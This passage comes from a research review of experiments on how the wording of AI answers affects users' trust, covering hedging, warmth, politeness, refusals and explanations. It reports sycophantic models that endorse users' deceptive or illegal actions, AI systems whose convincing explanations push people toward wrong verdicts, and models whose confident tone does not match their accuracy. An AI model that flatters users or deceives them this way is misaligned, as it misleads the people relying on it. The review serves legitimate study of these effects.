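Plain wording also doubled the odds of a switch compared with hedged wording. Assertive wording produced a larger shift than hedging but didn't detectably increase switching. Wu and colleagues conclude that sounding too sure may discourage people from changing sides. That may be true, but they compared plain and assertive wording each with hedged wording, and don't report a direct test between the two. Their evidence that hedging makes an answer less persuasive is therefore stronger than their evidence that overconfidence does.

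The main analysis combines both tasks to estimate the effects of detail and confidence. It treats wording as having the same effect on facts and opinions, so it can't show whether "undoubtedly" is more persuasive about the Olympics than about zoos. People who were less certain at first, with sliders near the middle, moved more. The answer's level of confidence also made more difference to them.

People moved away from the AI's stance in 19.3% of trials. The rate was about 23% with hedged responses and between 17% and 18% with either of the other wordings. Misreading explains some of these shifts, because people misidentified the AI's stance in about a tenth of trials and usually moved away from its actual stance when they did. But they misread hedged responses about as often as the others, so misreading doesn't explain why they moved away more often after hedged responses.

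Wu and colleagues suggest that hedging erodes trust, but some participants may have been responding sensibly to the hedging. Someone who is 95% sure that the Games were in Rio might drop to 85% after the AI says they "might" have been in Rio. The formula counts this as a move of 10 points against the AI, even though the person still agrees with it and has taken its uncertainty into account.

Hedging made people less accurate on factual claims, because the AI was always correct and they moved towards its view less when it hedged. The experiment didn't test how wording affects people when the AI is wrong. Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Some of them may have done badly because they ignored the AI, so excluding them may have made it seem slightly more persuasive.

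### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedging is more useful when the AI can be wrong. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges like the one in the title made people less confident in the system and less inclined to agree with it. According to *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), the hedges reduced overreliance and made people's judgments more accurate.

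Warren and colleagues note that reactions in Kim and colleagues' experiment were highly sensitive to how the AI phrased its uncertainty. Wu and colleagues cite two other experiments. In one, people who saw phrases like "I'm not sure" were more likely to check the answer themselves. In the other, by Xu, Song and Lee (2025), people trusted the AI more, were more satisfied and performed better when it expressed moderate uncertainty than when it expressed too little or too much.

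The benefit of hedging depends on which answers are hedged. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people accept 80% of plain answers but only 60% of hedged ones. If the AI never hedges, people accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. If it hedges every answer, they accept 48 right and 12 wrong, so they lose 16 right answers to avoid 4 wrong ones. If it could hedge only the wrong answers, they would avoid the same 4 wrong answers and still accept 64 right ones.

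This may be why the results of Kim and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues seem to conflict. For factual claims, Wu and colleagues used only correct answers, and hedging a correct answer has a drawback and no benefit.

### Marking or hiding doubtful passages

A long answer is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong, so a single "I'm not sure" at the start does little to help readers find the mistakes. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested that chatbots should highlight the parts that need checking. Do and Geyer tested this idea against several alternatives, including one in which the reader never sees the doubtful parts.

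The participants were 148 employees of IBM, where the researchers also worked. They read AI-written biographies of little-known people, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. They then judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a Wikipedia page to check.

One group saw the original text, another saw it with the doubtful parts highlighted in orange, and a third saw it with the reliable parts highlighted in blue. For a fourth group, Do and Geyer replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]". For the last group, they made those parts vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s".

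| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Trust in the AI, out of 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Removing the doubtful parts or making them vague led to more correct judgments than highlighting them. The other differences in correct judgments weren't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that hiding these parts is better than leaving the text alone, or that highlighting them is worse. Both kinds of hiding produced more trust than any of the other three versions.

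The poor result for highlighting is odd because the highlights were based on human fact-checking. A reader who rejected everything in orange and accepted everything else should have done very well. Perhaps participants didn't understand the highlights or didn't believe them. Do and Geyer cite another study in which users were confused about why an AI would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. Fewer people in the highlighting group opened the Wikipedia page, perhaps because they thought the AI had already done the checking, but that difference could also be due to chance.

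The task may also have favoured hiding. Participants had to judge each statement using only the biography and the Wikipedia page. Once the false claim about Paris was hidden, a statement that the man moved to Paris in 1950 had no support in the text, which made it easier to reject. In everyday use, people would also want to know what was missing.

Hiding text is riskier than highlighting it when the system can't reliably tell which parts are wrong. Do and Geyer used human labels and corrected the vague versions by hand, but a real system would sometimes remove true and important information, and the reader would have little chance of noticing. Highlighting at least leaves the full text in place. But in a study cited by Warren and colleagues, highlighting uncertain passages made people more likely to reject correct answers, even though it reduced overreliance.

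### When trusting a confident answer makes sense

Calling people biased for trusting confident answers may be unfair. A doctor who says "I'm certain" is usually more likely to be right than one who says "I'm guessing", so listeners have good reason to consider confidence. Warren and colleagues assigned confidence at random, which removed a link between confidence and correctness that people may have learned to rely on elsewhere.

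The objection is a good one if an AI's "I'm sure" answers are right more often than its "I think" answers. But an AI's hedges can be unrelated to whether its answers are right. Suppose it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and sounds sure in 72 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Its sure and unsure answers are then both right 80% of the time, so readers can't use its tone to judge which answers to trust more.

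Evidence suggests that the tone of many AI models has been a poor guide to their accuracy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found models hedged little because they favoured sounding helpful and decisive, and other work that found their hedges inconsistent. It also cites a 2023 study in which models gave their explanations an average confidence of 94%, and their confidence stayed high even when the explanations were poor.

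While preparing their materials, Wu and colleagues also found that the model they used didn't add words like "might" or "possibly" unless they asked for them. The experiment by Hosking and colleagues shows how easily a developer can change how confident a model sounds. One hidden sentence made the same models sound far more authoritative without giving them any new knowledge.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a training method that made models' hedges match their actual uncertainty better, so confident wording could become a more reliable sign of accuracy. The studies the paper reviews date from 2023 to 2025 and often covered only a few models, so they are weak evidence about the systems people use in late 2026. For now, readers have no general reason to assume that a confident tone means an accurate answer, although it may be a useful sign in a particular system that someone has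 tested.

Even when an AI's stated confidence matches its accuracy, it can mislead people who misunderstand it. The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed interpreted confidence scores very differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". If "85% confident" means that about 15 in every 100 such answers are wrong, she would accept those 15 without checking them.

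## Experiments on warm, polite and blunt wording

Warmth and politeness, unlike an honest "I'm not sure", are usually no guide to whether an answer is right. Researchers have tested whether people still believe a friendly answer more readily, and whether they ignore good advice because it sounds bossy.

### False health claims from a chatty assistant

In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a list, and it replied with false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Some people got a highly conversational version of the assistant and others got a less conversational one. People found the false information more credible from the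 more conversational version.

Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical and, unlike people, can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. They argue that a chatty reply makes this belief less likely to come to mind, so people trust the assistant more.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because Liao and Sundar could randomly assign the assistant's style but not what people thought about machines. Someone who trusted the assistant for another reason might also have been less likely to see it as mechanical. In an earlier conference abstract about the experiment, Liao and Sundar instead attributed the effect to social presence, the feeling of dealing with another person. Both explanations may be partly right. Social presence also helped explain the results of *Conversational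 presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, in which people watched or listened to someone else's exchanges with a chatbot.

The experiment also tested ways of making people more sceptical. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Another had to click a button to check the information before going on, a third could click it if they wished, and a fourth had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of the people who could choose whether to check did so.

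People who chose to check may have been doubtful already, so what they found may not fully explain their lower trust. A compulsory check avoids this problem because everyone has to check, including people who believe the answer. It would be less convenient for someone who might ask a chatbot dozens of questions a day.

Since the assistant gave everyone false information, the experiment can't show whether a chatty style makes people believe everything more or only makes them worse at spotting errors. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) tested both true and false claims. The researchers showed 405 people in Poland four short health texts in the form of an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two of the texts were true, including one saying that vitamin C doesn't prevent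 infections. The false ones promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication. Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts |
|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 |

The format made no detectable difference to how credible people found true texts, but they found false texts more credible as a conversation than as an article. True texts were therefore rated about a point more credible than false ones in the article format, but only half a point more credible in the ChatGPT format. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that articles may encourage people to read more critically. That would explain why only the false texts were rated higher in the other formats, since critical reading reduces the credibility of false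 claims more than that of true ones.

The false texts were even more credible as forum posts, so the effect isn't specific to AI. It also may not be due to conversational wording, because the article had a photograph and share buttons, while the forum post came from a user whose name suggested medical expertise. There were only two false texts, so it is hard to know whether the result would hold for less outlandish claims.

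### A warm chatbot that was wrong half the time

People can usually look things up when they doubt a chatbot, so in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people use the web while they answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. For example, when the question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, the chatbot said either bottlenose dolphins (right) or Asian elephants (wrong).

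Half of the experiment's design concerned whether participants got a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to "dive in" further. The researchers had an AI rewrite the neutral answers in a warm style, so the two versions made the same claims.

They report the effect of warmth in log-odds. If $p$ is the probability that someone chooses the chatbot's answer, the log-odds are

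$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth raised the log-odds of agreeing with it by 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance with the warm one.

| Chatbot's answer | Change in log-odds of agreeing | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | 2.1 | .030 |
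| Right | 0.66 | 1.9 | .057 |
| All answers together | 0.47 | 1.6 | .077 |

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the result for wrong answers because it is the only one with a p-value below the usual threshold of .05. But the estimate for right answers is nearly as large, and the two p-values fall just on either side of .05. A simpler interpretation is that warmth makes people somewhat more likely to agree with a chatbot whether or not it is right. The result for all answers together is too uncertain to show which interpretation is correct.

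Warmth had no significant effect on how often people got the question right, even when the chatbot was wrong. This could be true even if more of them were following its wrong answers, because each question had four options. Someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could still miss the correct one, dolphins, by choosing one of the other two.

Warmth also did not detectably change how often people checked the chatbot's answers. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, and 82 people consulted ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth matters later, when sources conflict and people must decide which to believe. They also think it works without people noticing, since only 7 participants mentioned it when asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the 7 mentioned it as a negative,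 and one complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

The estimates warrant caution for two reasons. The analysis adjusts for people's trust in chatbots, which they reported after the quiz. If warmth made them more trusting, the adjustment could hide part of its effect. The two chatbots also differed fairly little in warmth, with people rating the neutral one 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66. Comparing the warm chatbot with a colder one might have produced a larger effect.

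The results also differ from those of the same researchers' flood-barrier experiment, in which warm wording seemed to make an AI's arguments slightly less persuasive. In that experiment the AI argued against a panel of experts, whereas here it answered quiz questions. People may welcome praise and emojis more in a quiz answer than in an argument about flood defences.

### Good advice that people resented

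The way advice is worded can also make people less willing to follow it, even when they know it is sound. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 Americans to imagine they were about to ignore a sensible recommendation. In one scenario, a person with high blood pressure had decided to eat more healthily but now wanted fast food. Participants told a chatbot what they were about to do, and it tried to change their minds.

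The chatbot used one of three styles. The direct version told people what not to do and what to do instead, as in "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite version used phrases such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered". The third version appeared to let its disapproval slip and then correct itself, for example by calling a new television "a, um, less necessary" purchase. Each participant tried the chatbot in two situations, one about their own life and one about wider society, such as whether to vote.

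| | Direct | Polite | Slips and hesitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change their plans | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Plans unaffected | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The first four rows are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The percentages are based on people's written comments about their plans, which a researcher sorted without knowing which style each person had seen. The remaining comments came from people who reconsidered their plans but didn't say they would change them.

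People were three times as likely to say they would change their plans after the polite version as after the direct one. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom. One participant said the direct chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". A study that measured only perceived correctness would have missed this reaction.

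Some people also found the polite chatbot bland or patronising, and one said they would "probably just forget about it". The version with slips was more surprising, and several people likened it to a sarcastic friend. Others found it rude or too silly to take seriously. One person said the odd wording made it seem "not a very reliable thing to base decisions off of". Cox and colleagues found such doubts about the chatbot's competence in written comments and didn't measure competence on a scale, so it isn't clear how common they were.

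The polite and direct messages in the experiment differed in more than tone. "You should not eat a large pizza" is stronger advice than "have you considered trying a lighter meal". Some polite messages also gave a reason, for example that vegetables and grains might be healthier, while the direct messages were meant to contain only the instructions. People may therefore have been responding partly to the milder advice or the added reasons. A cleaner test would compare "You should not eat a large pizza, because of your blood pressure" with a kinder sentence that is equally firm and gives the same reason.

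The analysis also treated two comments from the same person as if they came from different people, which makes the differences between the percentages seem more reliable than they are. Participants were only imagining what they would do, and someone who agrees to skip pizza in a hypothetical scenario may find that harder in real life.

Bluntness can sometimes motivate people. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment in which an impolite robot made people feel more competitive and exercise harder than a polite one did. Participants found the polite robots friendly but sometimes insincere. People who want a coach to push them may accept a tone they would resent from a chatbot that comments on what they eat.

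### Who responds to which tone

An average can hide the effect of a tone if people respond to it in opposite ways. Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) looked for such differences between people in three online experiments, reported in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, using tones such as formal, authoritative and humorous.

The first experiment involved 292 people and a set of invented films. Each person rated how much they wanted to watch seven of them, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the same films again after reading a neutral advertisement for each, and once more after reading a version in another tone. A control group read neutral advertisements both times. Okoso and colleagues measured the effect of tone by the average change between the last two ratings:

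$$d = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\left(s_{i,\text{tone}} - s_{i,\text{neutral}}\right)$$

Here, $s_{i,\text{tone}}$ is a person's rating of film $i$ after the last advertisement, and $s_{i,\text{neutral}}$ is the rating before it. If a romantic advertisement raises someone's ratings of two films by a point each and leaves the other five unchanged, $d$ is 2/7, or about 0.29.

The average change in ratings didn't differ significantly between the tones. But older people tended to raise their ratings after formal advertisements (r = 0.31) and lower them after romantic ones (r = −0.31), though age accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in each case. The average may also hide opposite reactions to the same tone. One person gave higher ratings because the romantic language was richer, while another lost interest because it felt overdone.

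In the second experiment, 338 people gave their views on controversial questions, such as whether zoos should exist, and read an AI's arguments in favour. This time, tone affected people's responses regardless of their age, gender or personality. Tone may have had a more consistent effect because people were weighing arguments on questions with no agreed answer, whereas in the first experiment many chose films by genre and ignored the advertisement.

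The third experiment used a higher-stakes task. With the help of an AI's risk score and its reasons for the score, 215 participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. The effect of tone depended on the participant. If the same were true of judges or parole officers, two of them could respond differently to the same assessment because only one liked its tone.

Okoso and colleagues describe the content as identical across tones, but some of the rewritten advertisements contained stronger praise. The neutral advertisement for one film read that it "presents a dramatic narrative", while the formal version read that it was "sure to captivate and inspire". Readers who became more interested might have been responding to the extra praise. None of the tones was rude or condescending, so these experiments can't show whether an insulting explanation makes people reject a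 good prediction.

### The wording of refusals

Refusals should make a cleaner test of tone, because the decision can stay the same while the wording changes. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to write a text to her sister that pretends to come from their mother. The chatbot could reply "No, I won't write that" or "I'm sorry, I know you want to sort this out, but I won't write that." She gets no text either way, so if the longer reply annoys her less, the reason is its wording.

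The comparison isolates tone less well if the kinder reply also explains that the text would deceive her sister, since that adds a justification. Offering to help her write as herself weakens the comparison further, because she might prefer that reply for giving her some of the help she wanted, regardless of its tone.

Cox and colleagues cite two studies of refusals. In one, about friends, people saw refusals containing words such as "could" and "should" as polite, but this softer wording didn't necessarily stop them from asking again. In the other, people generally thought that robots should respond to inappropriate requests directly and formally rather than indirectly and informally.

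This preference for directness contrasts with the reactions to the chatbot that gave lifestyle advice. One possible reason is that advice leaves the decision to the user, so a command seems out of place. A refusal is already a decision, and if it is too soft, the user may think there is room to negotiate. But what people think a robot should say may differ from how they react when a chatbot refuses their request.

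Refusals are unpopular, so it matters to developers how much, if at all, polite wording helps. In ratings that Hosking and colleagues collected, refusals lowered quality scores more than factual errors did. If kinder wording recovered most of that loss, developers could make refusals more acceptable without making the system refuse less often. If it recovered little, raters would still favor systems that answered instead of refusing.

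### Warmth is different from agreement

An answer can be sycophantic without being warm, so researchers need to test the two separately. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of AI taking the user's side. They first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. If people approved of 40 out of 100 actions, the models would approve of about 60.

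The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. Even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The Decoder reports that 75% of participants who used a non-sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% of those who used a sycophantic one.

In two experiments described in a 2025 preprint with the same title, participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic AI's responses as better, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. Developers who train a model on such ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic, as in the cases Shapira and colleagues analysed.

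Cheng and colleagues also varied tone separately from agreement, making some responses warm and human and others neutral and machine-like. According to The Decoder, tone did not significantly change how much people thought they were at fault or how willing they were to resolve the conflict, but it moderately affected their moral trust in the AI. Tone may still have a small effect on willingness, but the results suggest that the AI's agreement, rather than its warmth, discouraged people from making amends.

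Besides agreeing with the user more, the sycophantic responses were much less likely than the non-sycophantic ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants may have become less willing to apologise because the AI endorsed what they had done, because it left out the other person's side, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing an answer that takes the user's side but also describes how the other person might feel, such as "You don't need to apologise, though your sister was probably hurt."

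Some people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong, so being less willing to apologise isn't always a mistake. But an AI that approves of users far more often than other people do is likely to reassure some who should apologise. Making it sound less warm without changing its advice would probably do little to prevent this.

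## Experiments on reasons and explanations

People often cite a psychology experiment from the 1970s as proof that giving any reason makes a request more persuasive, even if the reason adds no information. If the same were true of AI answers, an explanation would work much like a warm tone, and people would believe an answer more readily if it came with an explanation, however poor.

### An empty reason at the photocopier

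Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at a university in New York. An experimenter with 5 or 20 pages to copy asked to go ahead of each person. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a reason, either "because I'm in a rush" or "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

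| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was big. Langer and colleagues explain this with scripts, familiar patterns that people follow without much thought. A request followed by a reason fits the script for granting a favour, so people agree if the favour takes little effort. If it takes more, they start to consider the content of the reason.

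The famous result depends on only 30 people. After the empty reason, 14 of 15 agreed, and after no reason, 9 of 15 did. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculates that this 33-point difference has a standard error of 14 points, so it is barely statistically significant. Across both sizes of favour, 50% agreed after the empty reason and 37.5% after none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that empty reasons work for small favours but not big ones is also weak, because that comparison has a standard error of 19 points. Gelman adds that popular accounts usually leave out the big favours. The man who ran half the sessions also knew what the researchers expected to find.

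Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran three similar studies at photocopiers, with 82, 42 and 96 people. The results of Langer and colleagues did not replicate in the studies with 42 and 96 people. In the study with 82, people agreed less often when they heard "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard "because I feel really sick". Both are phrased as reasons, so people must have been paying some attention to the content. Folkes didn't use exactly the same conditions as the original study, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

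Even if the original result is right, it concerns letting a stranger go first, a courtesy that doesn't require believing anything. People may hear "because I have to make copies" as a slightly more polite way of asking. Agreeing for that reason isn't a mistake in the way that believing a false claim because of an empty reason is.

### Empty reasons from an AI

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested the idea with a computer program in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). Thirty people, in three groups, tried a program that recommended food and gave a real explanation, an empty one or none. People seemed to trust the program about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. But with so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference.

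A larger experiment came closer to how people use chatbots. Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Right, No Matter Why*, asked 300 Americans to rate ten health claims from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). An AI fact-checker then told them whether each claim was likely to be true, and they could change their rating. The fact-checker was wrong about half of the claims.

One group saw only the AI's verdicts. Another also saw bad explanations, which were vague, supported the opposite verdict, or had nothing to do with the claim (one talked about cats when the claim was about humans). The last group saw plausible explanations that ChatGPT wrote. The table gives averages over the ten claims.

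| What came with the verdict | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides, or took a side after having none |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 24% |
| Bad explanation | 60% | 25% |
| Plausible explanation | 69% | 35% |

Most of the AI's influence came from its verdict alone. People evidently noticed the quality of explanations, because plausible ones moved more of them than bad ones did. Contrary to what the photocopier experiment would suggest, people who saw bad explanations followed the AI about as often as people who saw none. They did so even though 42% of them complained in their comments about the quality of the advice.

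Majority opinion shows the effect of plausible explanations more clearly. The AI gave wrong verdicts on five claims, and before seeing its advice, most participants were right about three of them. The majority was still right about all three after seeing the verdicts alone, and about two after seeing bad explanations. After seeing plausible explanations, the majority was wrong about all three. Participants had little reason to be careful because they weren't penalized for wrong ratings, and people deciding about their own health might have resisted the advice more.

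Explanations can also lead people to underestimate a system's accuracy. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found this in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an experiment with a program that classified images, when the program's explanations made little sense to people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which tested an assistant that teaches chess, argues that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not the explanations are correct. These findings may be compatible, because a learner can enjoy getting an explanation without thinking that the program plays well. They mean that a satisfaction survey is a poor test of how good explanations are.

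### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues measured how much a convincing explanation increases people's belief in a wrong AI verdict. Their 1,192 American participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI then called each one true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only verdicts, and others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model, and filtered for quality by the researchers.

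| Headline and the AI's wrong verdict | Effect of the verdict alone on belief | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, called true | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True headline, called false | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Adding explanations increased the effect of the wrong verdicts on people's beliefs by over 40%, but most of the combined effect still came from the verdicts, as in the experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues. People who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind weren't detectably harder to mislead. Those who said they knew about a subject were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

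The paper's title makes the stronger claim that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones. Danry and colleagues did find that ratings changed more after deceptive explanations, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may be more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that people who were already right had less room to move towards the truth. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't included this comparison in their preregistered analysis.

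Danry and colleagues also tested whether people notice bad logic. Suppose an AI says that a town has banned cars because its mayor cycles to work. They call such an explanation logically invalid, because the mayor could cycle to work even if the town hadn't banned cars. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid.

The experiment gives only partial evidence that people can detect bad logic, because the result for true headlines doesn't fit. If people had recognized invalid arguments that a true headline was false, they should have believed the headline more. The estimate was instead slightly in the opposite direction (−0.31) and wasn't statistically significant.

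Some of the trivia materials may also have been faulty. One published example lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This mistake doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

In the experiments by Sergeeva and by Danry and their colleagues, an explanation added both a reason and more text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) varied the amount of text. Participants saw a question and an AI's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and others with a short one (24 to 34 words). The rest gave no reason, only a sentence such as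 "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers also varied how sure the answers sounded.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. Wu and colleagues likewise found that detailed responses moved people's beliefs further than brief ones. Longer explanations would be helpful if they raised confidence mainly in right answers. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called AUC. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the person was more confident in the right one:

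$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer got the higher rating}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

Suppose someone rates two right answers 90% and 60% likely to be correct, and two wrong answers 80% and 50%. There are four ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer has the higher rating in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.5. If longer explanations raised all four ratings by five percentage points, the person would be more confident but the AUC would still be 0.75.

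The average AUC was poor both with long explanations (0.54) and with no reasons (0.57), and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference between the two as if there was one. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, did much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

Participants had little chance of checking the explanations, though. Many of the questions were multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, and most participants weren't specialists. When they had to answer these questions themselves, they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. People who knew the subject might have got more out of the longer explanations.

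### Reasoning shown beside the answer

Many AI systems now show step-by-step reasoning along with their answers. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) reports an online experiment on how seeing this reasoning affects people's trust and decisions. Each of the 68 participants entered six factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI gave a yes-or-no answer with its reasoning, and participants accepted or rejected the answer.

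The reasoning was sound for half of the questions and flawed for the other half. It ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing hesitation, or neither, and every participant saw all six combinations. The researchers also divided participants into three groups. One group saw the reasoning immediately, another saw it after a short delay, and the third had to click a button to see it.

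| Version of the reasoning | Trust in the information, out of 5 | Trust in the AI system, out of 5 | Accepted the answer | Confidence in own decision, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.09 | 3.87 | 94% | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 3.81 | 3.64 | 86% | 5.47 |
| Sounded certain | 4.14 | 3.95 | 96% | 5.96 |
| No sentence about certainty | 3.97 | 3.76 | 91% | 5.59 |
| Sounded hesitant | 3.75 | 3.55 | 84% | 5.31 |
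| Shown at once | 3.92 | 3.70 | 89% | 5.66 |
| Shown after a delay | 3.91 | 3.83 | 95% | 5.60 |
| Shown on request | 4.03 | 3.74 | 88% | 5.59 |

Flawed reasoning lowered trust, confidence and acceptance, but the sentence about certainty mattered at least as much. Acceptance was 12 points higher when the reasoning sounded certain than when it sounded hesitant, and 8 points higher when it was sound than when it was flawed. The certain and hesitant versions of the sentence each appeared equally often with sound and flawed reasoning, so the sentence carried no information about whether the reasoning was sound.

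Sun and colleagues warn that confident wording could make people trust weak reasoning. That is plausible, but the published averages combine sound and flawed reasoning, so they don't show how much confident wording makes up for a flaw. The timing of the reasoning had no significant effect, though with only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

It is also unclear whether the people who rejected answers made better decisions. In the published example, the flawed reasoning puts Miami in California, then says that the city is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Both versions give this same answer. If the other questions worked the same way, everyone who rejected an answer because of flawed reasoning made a worse decision by rejecting a correct answer, even though they were right to think less of the reasoning.

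Several participants noticed this kind of mismatch. One wrote that the final answer "seemed more right" than the reasoning, which made them more wary. Others said they used the steps to find where an answer had gone wrong, or to see whether the AI had considered what they were thinking about. Sun and colleagues conclude that people use reasoning to check answers and decide how far to trust them. These are self-reports, though, and people who say they checked each step may only have skimmed.

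Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning would have. The experiment can't show this, because every version included reasoning or offered it at the click of a button. A chatbot designer would still need to know whether people judge answers better with or without reasoning.

### Visible thinking that gives no reasons

The "thinking" a chatbot displays sometimes gives no argument for its answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) studied displays that only described the chatbot's good intentions. They asked 234 Americans to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before responding, the chatbot showed some participants a five-second statement about wanting to be empathetic and non-judgmental, showed others one about relying on expert knowledge and evidence, and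 showed the rest no thinking. It then gave a short suggestion, which the researchers generated with the same instructions in all three versions.

| | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness, out of 100 | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust, out of 100 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth, out of 7 | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence, out of 7 | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
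| Would use it again, out of 7 | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

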